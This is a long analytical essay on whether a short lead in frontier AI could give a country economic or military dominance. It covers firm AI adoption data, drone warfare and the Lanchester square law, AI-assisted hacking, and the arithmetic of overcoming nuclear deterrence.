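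Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. The Census Bureau counts a two-person shop the same as a bank. Last winter, weighting firms by employment instead raised the share using AI from 18 to 32 percent. By October 2026, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

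Most of this use is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and two-thirds used it only to assist workers, without replacing any of their tasks. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives who regularly used AI averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

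The McKinsey survey found that AI use had spread but financial gains had not. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share whose organizations were using AI agents beyond pilot projects rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. At smaller companies, it stayed at 22 percent. Eighty percent of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent thought it had contributed to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Manufacturing was near the bottom, with only 3 percent of respondents reporting large-scale use of agents.

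McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, received 1,719 responses from 97 countries to its online survey, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The survey is better evidence of year-to-year change than of how many companies use AI. Profit is also an imperfect measure of output. If competing firms all become more efficient and cut their prices, customers gain while profits stay the same.

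### Spending has grown much faster

AI companies' income is a more optimistic sign, because firms are paying far more for AI than they did a year ago. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of more than $10,000 a year. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September, though the figure appears to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. Most respondents to the McKinsey survey planned to invest more in AI, even though about a fifth said costs had limited their use of it.

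Companies probably wouldn't keep increasing their AI spending if they got nothing in return. But this spending transfers money from customers to AI companies, so it raises national output only if the customers produce more than they otherwise would have. At the company described by He and colleagues, pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold while the AI bill rose 20-fold, so the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold. AI companies' revenue can therefore grow much faster than their customers' output. This revenue could still matter for the country that leads in AI because it could pay for more chips, as in Sytsma's model.

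### China's factories

None of these figures shows how quickly Chinese firms are adopting AI. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues compare AI use in programming across countries, using software trained to recognize AI-written code in more than 30 million GitHub commits. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, a "modest and shrinking lead" over other countries. Their *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) puts the increase in code contributions from AI at only 3.6 percent. GitHub probably gives an incomplete picture of China, where programmers also use domestic services.

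China has far more industrial robots than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted 2,027,000 in Chinese factories in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier (IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025)). Japan was second with 450,500. China installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54 percent of the world total. IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) ranks the United States between Japan (44,500 installations) and South Korea (30,600), so China installed roughly seven to ten times as many robots as the United States.

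China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to power factories and data centers. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the center of industrial policy, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

Most factory robots repeat programmed movements, so these numbers measure manufacturing strength better than AI use. They matter because AI that could run factories would be most valuable in the country with the most factories. The United States leads in models and chips, but it might have to build much of the equipment that China already owns. China could also struggle to expand as fast as the growth models require. If it kept installing 295,000 robots a year and none wore out, it would need almost seven years to double its 2024 stock. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about one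 year for physical capital soon after AGI.

### What a capability lead adds to output

If two countries adopt AI equally quickly, but firms in one always use models that are eight months newer, the follower gets the same increases in output eight months later. The leader's extra output is therefore about two-thirds of the growth that AI adds in a year. If AI raises productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, as executives expect, the leader would be about 0.3 percent ahead. Even if AI raised the whole economy's output by 30 percent in five years, matching its effect on software releases, the leader would be less than 4 percent ahead.

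A difference in adoption speed could matter more, as Ding's theory suggests. If one country achieved that 30 percent gain in five years and the other took ten, the faster country would be 14 percent ahead after five years, even if both used the same models. At present rates, neither country is likely to achieve that gain so soon. If adoption kept rising by about 8 percentage points a year, as it did over the past year, half of American firms would use AI by around the start of 2030, and many of them would still be learning to use it well.

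There would be strong evidence against the slow view if finished output started to keep pace with AI activity. In software, a new generation of models would have to increase releases, and people's use of the new software, nearly as much as it increased commits. If AI were doing the work of adoption, these gains would appear within weeks or a few months, in both old and new code. If the same change then spread to other industries, American output per hour might grow by 5 percent or more a year, instead of the usual 2 percent or so, even excluding data center construction.

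## How far does better AI become military strength?

Armed forces face most of the obstacles that slow AI adoption in firms, and their enemies also try to counter whatever they adopt. An army that finds targets faster gains little if its opponent learns to hide them better. A lead in AI becomes military strength only if the side that has it can use it in the field and the opponent can't counter it.

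Burdette and colleagues' January 2026 RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, divides warfare into four competitions where AI might matter: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the researchers ask what would happen if human brainpower were no longer a bottleneck. This is a generous assumption about AI, and the report does not predict when it will be true.

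### Quantity against quality

For decades, the United States has bought small numbers of very capable, expensive weapons. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to make large numbers of cheap weapons more attractive. An uncrewed aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and it can sit in storage for years like a missile. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie.

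The report illustrates the value of numbers with a model of attrition from the First World War, the Lanchester square law. Suppose that two sides have *A* and *B* aircraft, that each aircraft can fire at any enemy, and that *a* and *b* are the rates at which a single aircraft on each side destroys enemies. Losses then follow two equations:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

The quantity *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. Side *A* wins if it is positive, and side *B* wins if it is negative. A force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

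In ScienceBlog's account of the RAND example, 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, fight 950 cheap drones. Each side's strength is the lethality of its aircraft times the square of their number. That gives the jets 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. If both sides fought to the end, about 300 drones would survive, and the jets would have destroyed just over two drones for each jet lost.

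The ninefold advantage comes from comparing the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs could match the jets. The RAND researchers suggest that ninefold is about the largest quality advantage anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent. But History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND analysis of a US-Chinese air war that involved a quality advantage of 27 to 1. Overcoming that would take about 5.2 times as many aircraft.

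The square law may also overstate the value of numbers. Data from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War do not fit it and show no tactical advantage from massing aircraft. If a battle breaks up into separate duels, a linear law fits better, in which strength equals quality times numbers. The table compares the two laws, assuming for illustration that each jet costs as much as a J-20 and each drone as much as the robotic aircraft.

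| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of 300 jets (quality 9) | 810,000 | 2,700 |
| Strength of 950 drones (quality 1) | 902,500 | 950 |
| Drones needed to match the jets | 900 | 2,700 |
| Cost of those drones, measured in jets | 191 | 574 |

The drones cost about a third less than the jets they match under the square law, but almost twice as much under the linear law. AI that coordinated a swarm's fire might bring air combat closer to the square law than human pilots did, but this is untested in war.

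If numbers do matter more, the country with the best AI might gain less than the country with the most factories. The Israeli newspaper Globes, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, puts China's capacity at a million or more cheap drones a year, while the United States makes tens of thousands at several times the price. Under the square law, American drones would have to be 100 times as effective to offset a tenfold disadvantage in numbers. This comparison shows how large an advantage in effectiveness would be needed, but it doesn't predict who would win, because most of these drones are not fighter aircraft and few might reach a distant battlefield.

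### Hiding against finding

AI can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than human analysts. An army that found every enemy launcher and headquarters could destroy them with far fewer weapons. The same competition between detection and concealment determines whether a country could find another's nuclear missiles before launch.

Burdette and colleagues expect hiders to stay competitive with finders by using AI for deception. They imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. A hider can protect a tank without making it invisible, by surrounding it with so many plausible false targets that the attacker wastes its weapons or waits too long. An earlier War on the Rocks article had similarly argued that AI could help hiders as much as finders, or more.

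Part of the RAND argument is that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes. Missing information is a firmer limit. Even a superintelligent AI can't analyze a signal that no sensor picked up, although it could design better sensors or decide where to send them.

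China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), already practice both using decoys and detecting them. Defense One (2025) describes an air force drone regiment that added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study examined how to help underwater drones ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. An American force that relied on superior AI to find targets would therefore face an opponent trained to mislead it.

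### Command and cyber defense

Burdette and colleagues expect militaries to keep using mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, even as AI improves. They don't expect one AI system to direct every unit, or swarms to make all their own decisions, because front-line units and their headquarters each know things the other doesn't. Better AI would help both make decisions, but an enemy could still jam the communications between them.

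Chinese planners seem more attracted to central control. According to Globes, swarms could reduce the PLA's dependence on soldiers and commanders who have not fought a war since the late 1970s. Engineers at a university with military ties trained defending drones to pick out prey as hawks do, and attacking drones to evade them as pigeons do. In a five-against-five test, the defenders destroyed all five attackers in 5.3 seconds. But Defense One reports that the military newspaper *PLA Daily* warned in April 2025 that commanders could become too dependent on AI and amplify biases in its training data.

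Cyberattackers now have a structural advantage because they may need only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. The RAND researchers think AI could reduce this advantage by writing code with fewer flaws and by monitoring networks faster and on a larger scale than people can. In their key findings, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, they describe this as a long-term benefit and add that attackers will always be able to penetrate some networks. The defender's AI could also become a target, since an attacker who took control of it might gain access to everything it protects.

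The report advises the United States to prepare for "sophisticated and adaptive adversaries" and not to count on an unassailable first-mover advantage in AI. Someone who expects dominance could reply that a rival would be neither sophisticated nor adaptive if only the leader had superintelligence. That would weaken the argument about deception, because the rival would have no comparable AI to plan it. The arguments about numbers and missing information would still apply, since the rival could build cheap decoys and large stocks of drones before the leader's breakthrough.

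### Who can adopt a military innovation?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a military's ability to adopt an innovation depends on money and on its capacity for organizational change. Adoption takes less money when civilian industry already makes the technology, but it requires a lot of organizational change when officers must abandon their established roles, training and ways of fighting.

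Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganize extensively. Britain's navy pioneered them during the First World War, but the United States and Japan did more to reorganize their fleets around naval aviation, and most other navies could not afford to follow. Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide terrorism, which costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. Some older and richer groups did not adopt it, while newer ones did.

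Cheap drones and open-weight models lower the financial barrier to military AI, so organizational change may matter more. The country with the best models might then not make the best use of them. Horowitz, Kahn and Ruhl nevertheless accept in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* that advances in AI could shape the global order.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Engines of Power* (2021). They argue that most theories of military innovation concern particular weapons, such as nuclear bombs, and they use electricity to show how a general-purpose technology affects armed forces. The effects are broad. Electricity changed ships, communications and much else. The effects are also delayed, as they are in the civilian economy, and many are indirect. For example, cheap electricity made factories more productive and aluminum plentiful,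 which helped countries build aircraft.

On this theory, a country gains most if its civilian industry is good at using the technology and its military can draw on that industry. This favors the United States in software and China in manufacturing. The theory also suggests that military gains would come gradually, though they could come faster if AI itself invented the applications.

Other researchers give organizational change a similar role. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, tested AI against the four components of a "revolution in military affairs": new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and organizational change. It doubted that AI would fundamentally reshape military affairs. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) also argues that culture and doctrine will help determine how AI changes the balance of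 power. Black thinks AI could spread dangerous capabilities to more states and to armed groups, which would make dominance harder to achieve.

### What the Pentagon wants, and what slows it down

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. It predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", which is slower than many forecasts of dominance assume. Chinese plans are also long-term. RAND (2026), which studied more than 100 articles from journals linked to the PLA, places the PLA's AI programs in the context of a modernization effort that extends to mid-century.

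*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) examines how quickly the Pentagon might turn better AI into military strength. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities, and used autonomous drones as his example. He finds that the US military still uses AI mostly for narrow tasks, such as processing data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Decades of military superiority have left it with entrenched habits, slow procurement and a weakened industrial base. It would also need to replace Chinese drone components for which no substitutes yet exist.

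Steckler thinks a total war with an opponent such as China would remove most of these barriers, because leaders would approve new systems quickly and units would want to use them. But factories would still take time to expand, and the armed forces would have to redesign their training and supply lines around the new weapons. He warns that the war might not last long enough for the United States to make these changes.

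A slow military can waste a lead in AI. Suppose one country's models are eight months ahead, but it takes five years to turn a new capability into working equipment, while its rival takes four. The rival will field equivalent equipment four months earlier. If both take five years, the leader keeps its eight-month lead despite the long delay. The outcome depends on the difference between the two countries' delays, and a small difference could outweigh today's lead in models.

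Software reduces this problem because a military can install it on equipment it already owns. Steckler expects software tools to spread more easily than drones, though they too must work with old systems, and users must trust them.

### AI in Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine provides good evidence that AI lets some Ukrainian drones attack even when Russia jams the radio signals that link them to their operators. NDU Press (2026) describes how the operator selects a target before the drone flies into the jamming. A computer vision model then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone toward it. The American startup Auterion and the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone worked together to mass-produce drones with this kind of software.

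AI guidance in drones has a real military effect, but it owes little to a lead in frontier AI. More expensive weapons have used similar guidance since the 1970s, and it has since become cheap enough for disposable drones. Russia also uses AI in its drones, so neither side has kept the benefits to itself.

Xen and Creedican make stronger claims about Ukraine in *The Arsenal of Autonomy*. They write that medium-range drone units usually operate out to 80 kilometers but can now reach 300, and that this upper limit has at least doubled in a year. They credit greater autonomy and better communications but don't say how much each contributed. Xen, who writes under a pseudonym, knows the subject directly from fighting alongside Ukrainian forces, but the essay argues for a large American drone program. It also says that swarming is only beginning, and Steckler reports that drones still need a great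 deal of help from their pilots.

The 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran is a more direct test of whether an AI lead brings victory. Steckler finds that AI significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes, but that this "has neither led to strategic success" nor changed how the United States fights. Arquilla (2026) likewise argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again even with AI's help. Iran could still strike back, and its missiles hit five refueling aircraft and destroyed an E-3 early warning aircraft worth about $300 million, leaving the United States with 15 of them.

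The American lead over Iran in AI was surely far larger than its lead over China. If that lead was not enough to make a much weaker country submit, a lead of several months is unlikely to be enough against China with present systems. But the war is poor evidence about superintelligence, because the United States used AI mainly to help people do existing jobs faster. Bombing campaigns have often failed to achieve political goals, so the result may reflect the limits of air power more than those of AI. AI's contribution is also hard to measure, because it is unclear how many of the strikes would have happened without it.

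### The case for sudden gains

Many people who expect military dominance think these comparisons concern the wrong kind of AI. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) predicts that AI will exceed human cognitive ability within a decade, causing an "immediate and total disruption" of war, and offers a new philosophy of war for this future. The prediction becomes more plausible if we can identify how superhuman intelligence would produce stronger forces before rivals could respond.

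RAND's four competitions describe contests between familiar forces, but a superintelligence might discover a new kind of weapon that makes those contests irrelevant, as nuclear weapons did. Studying drones in Ukraine can't rule this out, but nobody can assign it a reliable probability because the weapon is unspecified and may be impossible.

AI could also speed up the development of weapons we already understand. Suppose a new missile takes three years to design, three to test and four to produce in quantity. If AI made design instantaneous, the missile would still take seven years. If AI also doubled the speed of testing and production, it would take three and a half. To finish within a year, testing and production would have to be seven times as fast. Simulation could replace some tests, but a military that skipped too many would not know whether its weapons worked.

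Autonomous factories could relieve the last constraint. Suppose a country makes 50,000 drones a year and wants to make a million. If its production capacity doubled every year, which is Davidson's estimate for physical capital soon after AGI, this would take a little over four years. If capacity doubled every month, it would take a little over four months. A sudden military gain through mass production therefore depends on the same rapid industrial growth as Davidson's account of one country outgrowing the world, and it would also require raw materials and explosives.

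A country might gain strength more quickly by using existing weapons better. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) observes that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather a large attacking force. It argues that drone swarms could make offense viable again if commanders have a clear concept for using them, and it explores possible operations in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. This would be a major change, but it still depends on the organizational work that Horowitz emphasizes, and a rival with many drones could copy the concept.

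The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is more doubtful about a sudden advantage. It concludes from interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises that military AI does not create "shock and awe" by itself. As armed forces come to depend on AI, their data, models and computers also become targets. A workshop can identify such weaknesses but can't show whether a superintelligence could protect itself against them.

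Most of these possibilities face a practical problem because the United States and China are months apart in AI, while new weapons usually take years to build. A lead this short matters only if the leader has either an enormous acceleration or a capability it can use as soon as the software works, and hacking comes closest to such a capability.

### Hacking as a present test

A government could use an AI hacker without building a factory or waiting for a new aircraft, because the targets are already connected to networks. If a lead in frontier AI can quickly become power over another country, hacking should be among the first places we see it happen.

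AI's cyberattack capabilities have grown quickly. By July 2026, the best American models could complete most of UK AISI's simulated network attack, and Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws. Leading open-weight models are several months behind the best models on such tests.

In September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company's 2025 safety framework associated this level with the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. This is OpenAI's judgment of its own model, and the company had reasons both to be cautious and to advertise the model's strength. The designation is evidence that the capability is serious, but it does not measure how much damage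 the model could do to a particular country.

There is no public evidence that any state has used these models to gain lasting leverage over another, for example by making a government change its policy for fear of an attack it could not prevent. The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that the models cannot provide such leverage, because they are less than a year old and a government that had broken into its rival's networks would want to keep this secret, perhaps to save its access for a war. A victim might also conceal the damage or not know about it.

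Even so, hacking is difficult to turn into lasting leverage. A government that threatens to use a flaw may have to reveal enough about it to be believed, which helps the victim find and fix it. An attack that works today may fail after a software update. The attacker and the defender can both search for new flaws, and the defender can use its own models or open ones. An attack can do severe damage without giving the attacker control, since the victim may restore its systems or retaliate by other means.

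Restricting access to the best model could give the leader a temporary advantage in both attack and defense. Its own companies and allies could use the model to repair their networks while rivals waited for something similar. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the arguments about whether AI favors attackers or defenders, also considers how far anyone can control access to advances in AI. A lag of four to seven months might be long enough to fix much modern software, but it would be too short to replace the old equipment in many power stations and factories, so the leader would remain vulnerable too.

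Whether this advantage lasted would depend on how quickly a rival repaired its military networks as well as how quickly AI improved. If, for years, the leader's models found serious flaws in those networks faster than the rival could fix them, the advantage could be worth more than any single attack. Outsiders might first notice the rival's military going back to paper and isolated networks, for example, or its systems failing repeatedly just after it had repaired them.

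## Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. Most of the case for AI-driven military dominance depends on overcoming it. If the United States could defeat China's army, navy and air force within a week, but China could still destroy Los Angeles, American leaders would hesitate to make any demand that China's government would fight to resist. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the winner of an AGI race will not "rule the world" unless AGI disrupts deterrence.

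Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it in November 2025 with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy explained that when nuclear weapons are involved, the outcome of a conflict depends less on wealth or arms than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side often cares more when its territory or its government's survival is at stake.

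### What an attacker would have to defeat

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Governments preserve it by hiding some weapons and putting others in silos strong enough to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. They also use several kinds of weapons, so that one technical breakthrough can't defeat them all. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers, but Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. A command network connects these forces to the leaders who can order a launch. The American network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars and command posts.

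AI might help an attacker find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, disrupt its command network, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects a country with superintelligence to locate the quietest submarines, sabotage its rival's nuclear forces with millions of tiny drones, and build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps even a few months, would be enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. He doesn't estimate what these systems would cost or how long they would take to build, and he concedes that unknown obstacles could slow progress.

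Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could endanger deterrence even without superintelligence or better robots. In this forecast, AI would do most of the engineering and paperwork involved in making weapons, so by the mid-2030s the leading country might build satellites, missiles and interceptors at a tenth of today's cost. Even if the forecast is right, the mid-2030s are a few years beyond the near term.

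### Finding the hidden weapons

Part of the argument predates today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technological advances were making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and better sensors threaten hidden forces. In an article for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Lieber and Press explain that accuracy also allows attacks that produce almost no radioactive fallout. Pimpale thinks a precise strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make a leader more willing to order it.

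An attacker already knows where the silos are but must destroy them before their missiles launch. Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which are much quieter than the ocean around them. Nuclear-powered submarines have collided because they are so hard to detect.

AI could help detect submarines by combining faint signals, such as sounds, magnetic disturbances and surface wakes. Pimpale suggests using satellites to spot submarines and underwater drones to follow them. Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of the ocean would require an enormous number of drones, most of which have limited endurance. Some sensors would also have to operate in waters where a rival could sabotage them. The rival could broadcast recordings of submarines as decoys and use its own sensors to protect the real ones near home. Winter-Levy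 cites Tom Stefanick's conclusion that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

A sudden acceleration in research could upset such a forecast. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), imagines AI making undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, but sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires. This is a thought experiment, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has a sound way to project AI's effect on science. A navy would also need time to turn the new science into sensors and spread them across the oceans.

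Mobile launchers look easier for AI to find. The United States probably collects more satellite images and signals than its analysts can examine, and China displays its launchers in public parades. AI trained on this material could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search and bombard. But the defender can respond cheaply, for example by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers, or moving the real ones at night and under cloud. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together.

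Many of these countermeasures would work even if the defender had much weaker AI, and a defender with good AI could do more. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception enough for nuclear deterrence to hold. His argument is particularly relevant to China, whose models are only months behind the best American ones.

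### Disrupting command

An attacker might not have to find every weapon immediately if it could delay the defender's order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could hack warning systems outright but thinks AI could find flaws that let the attacker confuse or delay them. Even a short delay would give the attacker more time to hunt for the remaining launchers.

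Nuclear command systems have many backups, which use different frequencies and software. Goldstein and Salib add that nobody can hack the weapons directly, because they are not connected to a network. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. AI would not help much against these bunkers, because the hard part is destroying them, not finding them.

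A country could also retaliate after a successful attack on its leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, designed to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the national command. Other countries could copy these arrangements or give more officers the authority to launch, though this would increase the risk of accidental war.

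Attacking command systems might even provoke the launch that the attacker wants to prevent. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* finds that technological change has made nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems more vulnerable. It also finds that several nuclear powers now demand more of these systems, so less damage to them could push those countries to escalate.

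### Intercepting the missiles

Even after a first strike, missile defense would have to track perhaps hundreds of surviving missiles traveling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys if it had reliable data about the decoys, but rivals have strong reasons to hide or distort that data.

Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of the 300 missiles fired at Israel. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the other three could have destroyed Israel's largest cities. Defending the whole United States against Russia or China would be far harder. Winter-Levy cites a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

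Pimpale expects AI to change these economics. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If interceptors cost $100,000, it would make sense to build more of them. But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and he expects AI to reduce costs about tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks optimistic. At the two space launch companies Pimpale examines, research, development and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing, materials and components. Pimpale argues that components would also become cheaper, because design and testing account for much of their price.

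Another problem with space-based interceptors is that only a few are near a launch site at any moment, because they orbit the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome deterrence, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, 50,000 interceptors could stop about 31 such missiles launched together from the same place. Missiles with a shorter powered flight would require many more interceptors.

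Building a missile shield also takes time. The Trump administration estimated three years for its planned shield, Golden Dome, which the essay considers generous. A rival eight months behind would have equivalent AI for more than two of those three years. It could see the interceptors going into orbit and use its AI to build more warheads, or weapons that missile defenses can't stop. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

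### The arithmetic of certainty

An attacker could combine all three approaches. No single approach would have to work perfectly, but the combination would have to come very close. If a country has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has the same independent chance, *p*, of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is *p*³⁰⁰. The last column of the table assumes the attacker also has missile defenses that stop each surviving weapon 90 percent of the time.

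| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets through the defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | almost zero | 5% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% | 99.7% |

With a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon and no missile defense, the attacker would face a 95 percent chance of retaliation. Defenses that stopped 90 percent of the surviving weapons would still leave about a 25 percent chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory.

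In reality, the weapons would not be destroyed independently of one another, which makes a completely successful attack more likely but a failed one much worse for the attacker. Suppose the 300 weapons were on six submarines, 50 on each, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine. Three weapons would still survive on average, but the chance that none survived would rise from 5 to 94 percent. In the remaining 6 percent of cases, at least 50 would survive.

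The attacker's mistakes would be correlated too. An AI that mistook one dummy launcher for a real one would probably make the same mistake elsewhere. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival can fool the AI in a way the attacker hasn't noticed, the chance of complete success can't be much above 90 percent, however accurate the AI seems.

An attacker also could not measure its chances of success in advance. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one weapon in 1,000 would survive, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. It could practice on its own submarines, which might behave differently from the rival's, or follow the rival's submarines in peacetime, though it wouldn't know about any it had never detected. Winter-Levy points out that testing malware on the rival's real command network might look like the start of an attack. A simulated network would be only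 as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one.

Strategists disagree about how much an attacker would gain from being able to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Under the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, it would gain very little, because even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been part of US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A country that could destroy 295 of its rival's 300 weapons might make more believable threats in a crisis, but it would not have a decisive military advantage, because the rival could still retaliate with the remaining five.

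### Real invulnerability and belief in it

Leaders would use such a capability only if they trusted it. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI has found all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. She asks whether the president would believe this, and with enough certainty to order a strike. A country could therefore have the ability to disarm its rival and never use it.

Believing in an ability that doesn't exist would be the more dangerous mistake. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. A president who wrongly thought the country was invulnerable might start a nuclear war that left neither side dominant.

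The rival's beliefs matter as well. A government that wrongly thought it had lost its second-strike capability might give in to a bluff. It might also put its missiles on higher alert, build more of them or consider attacking first. Pimpale expects such fears to affect policy before the leader has finished building anything.

A secret capability would give the rival less time to react. Winter-Levy notes that a country could secretly use AI to analyze intelligence it already collects, whereas others would see new satellites and interceptors. If AI improved from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, the country might have a real opportunity for a first strike before its rival adapted. This is the most plausible near-term route to disarming a major nuclear power, because it requires the least construction. But the system would be largely untested, and using it to threaten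 the rival would reveal that it existed.

### Could a leader bypass deterrence?

A country might get much of what it wanted while its rival's nuclear weapons still worked. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes "salami-slicing", in which the leading country makes a series of demands, none serious enough to justify nuclear war. It could back them with overwhelming conventional forces, propaganda and cyberattacks that are hard to trace. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment for a nuclear response, though he acknowledges that this might not be feasible.

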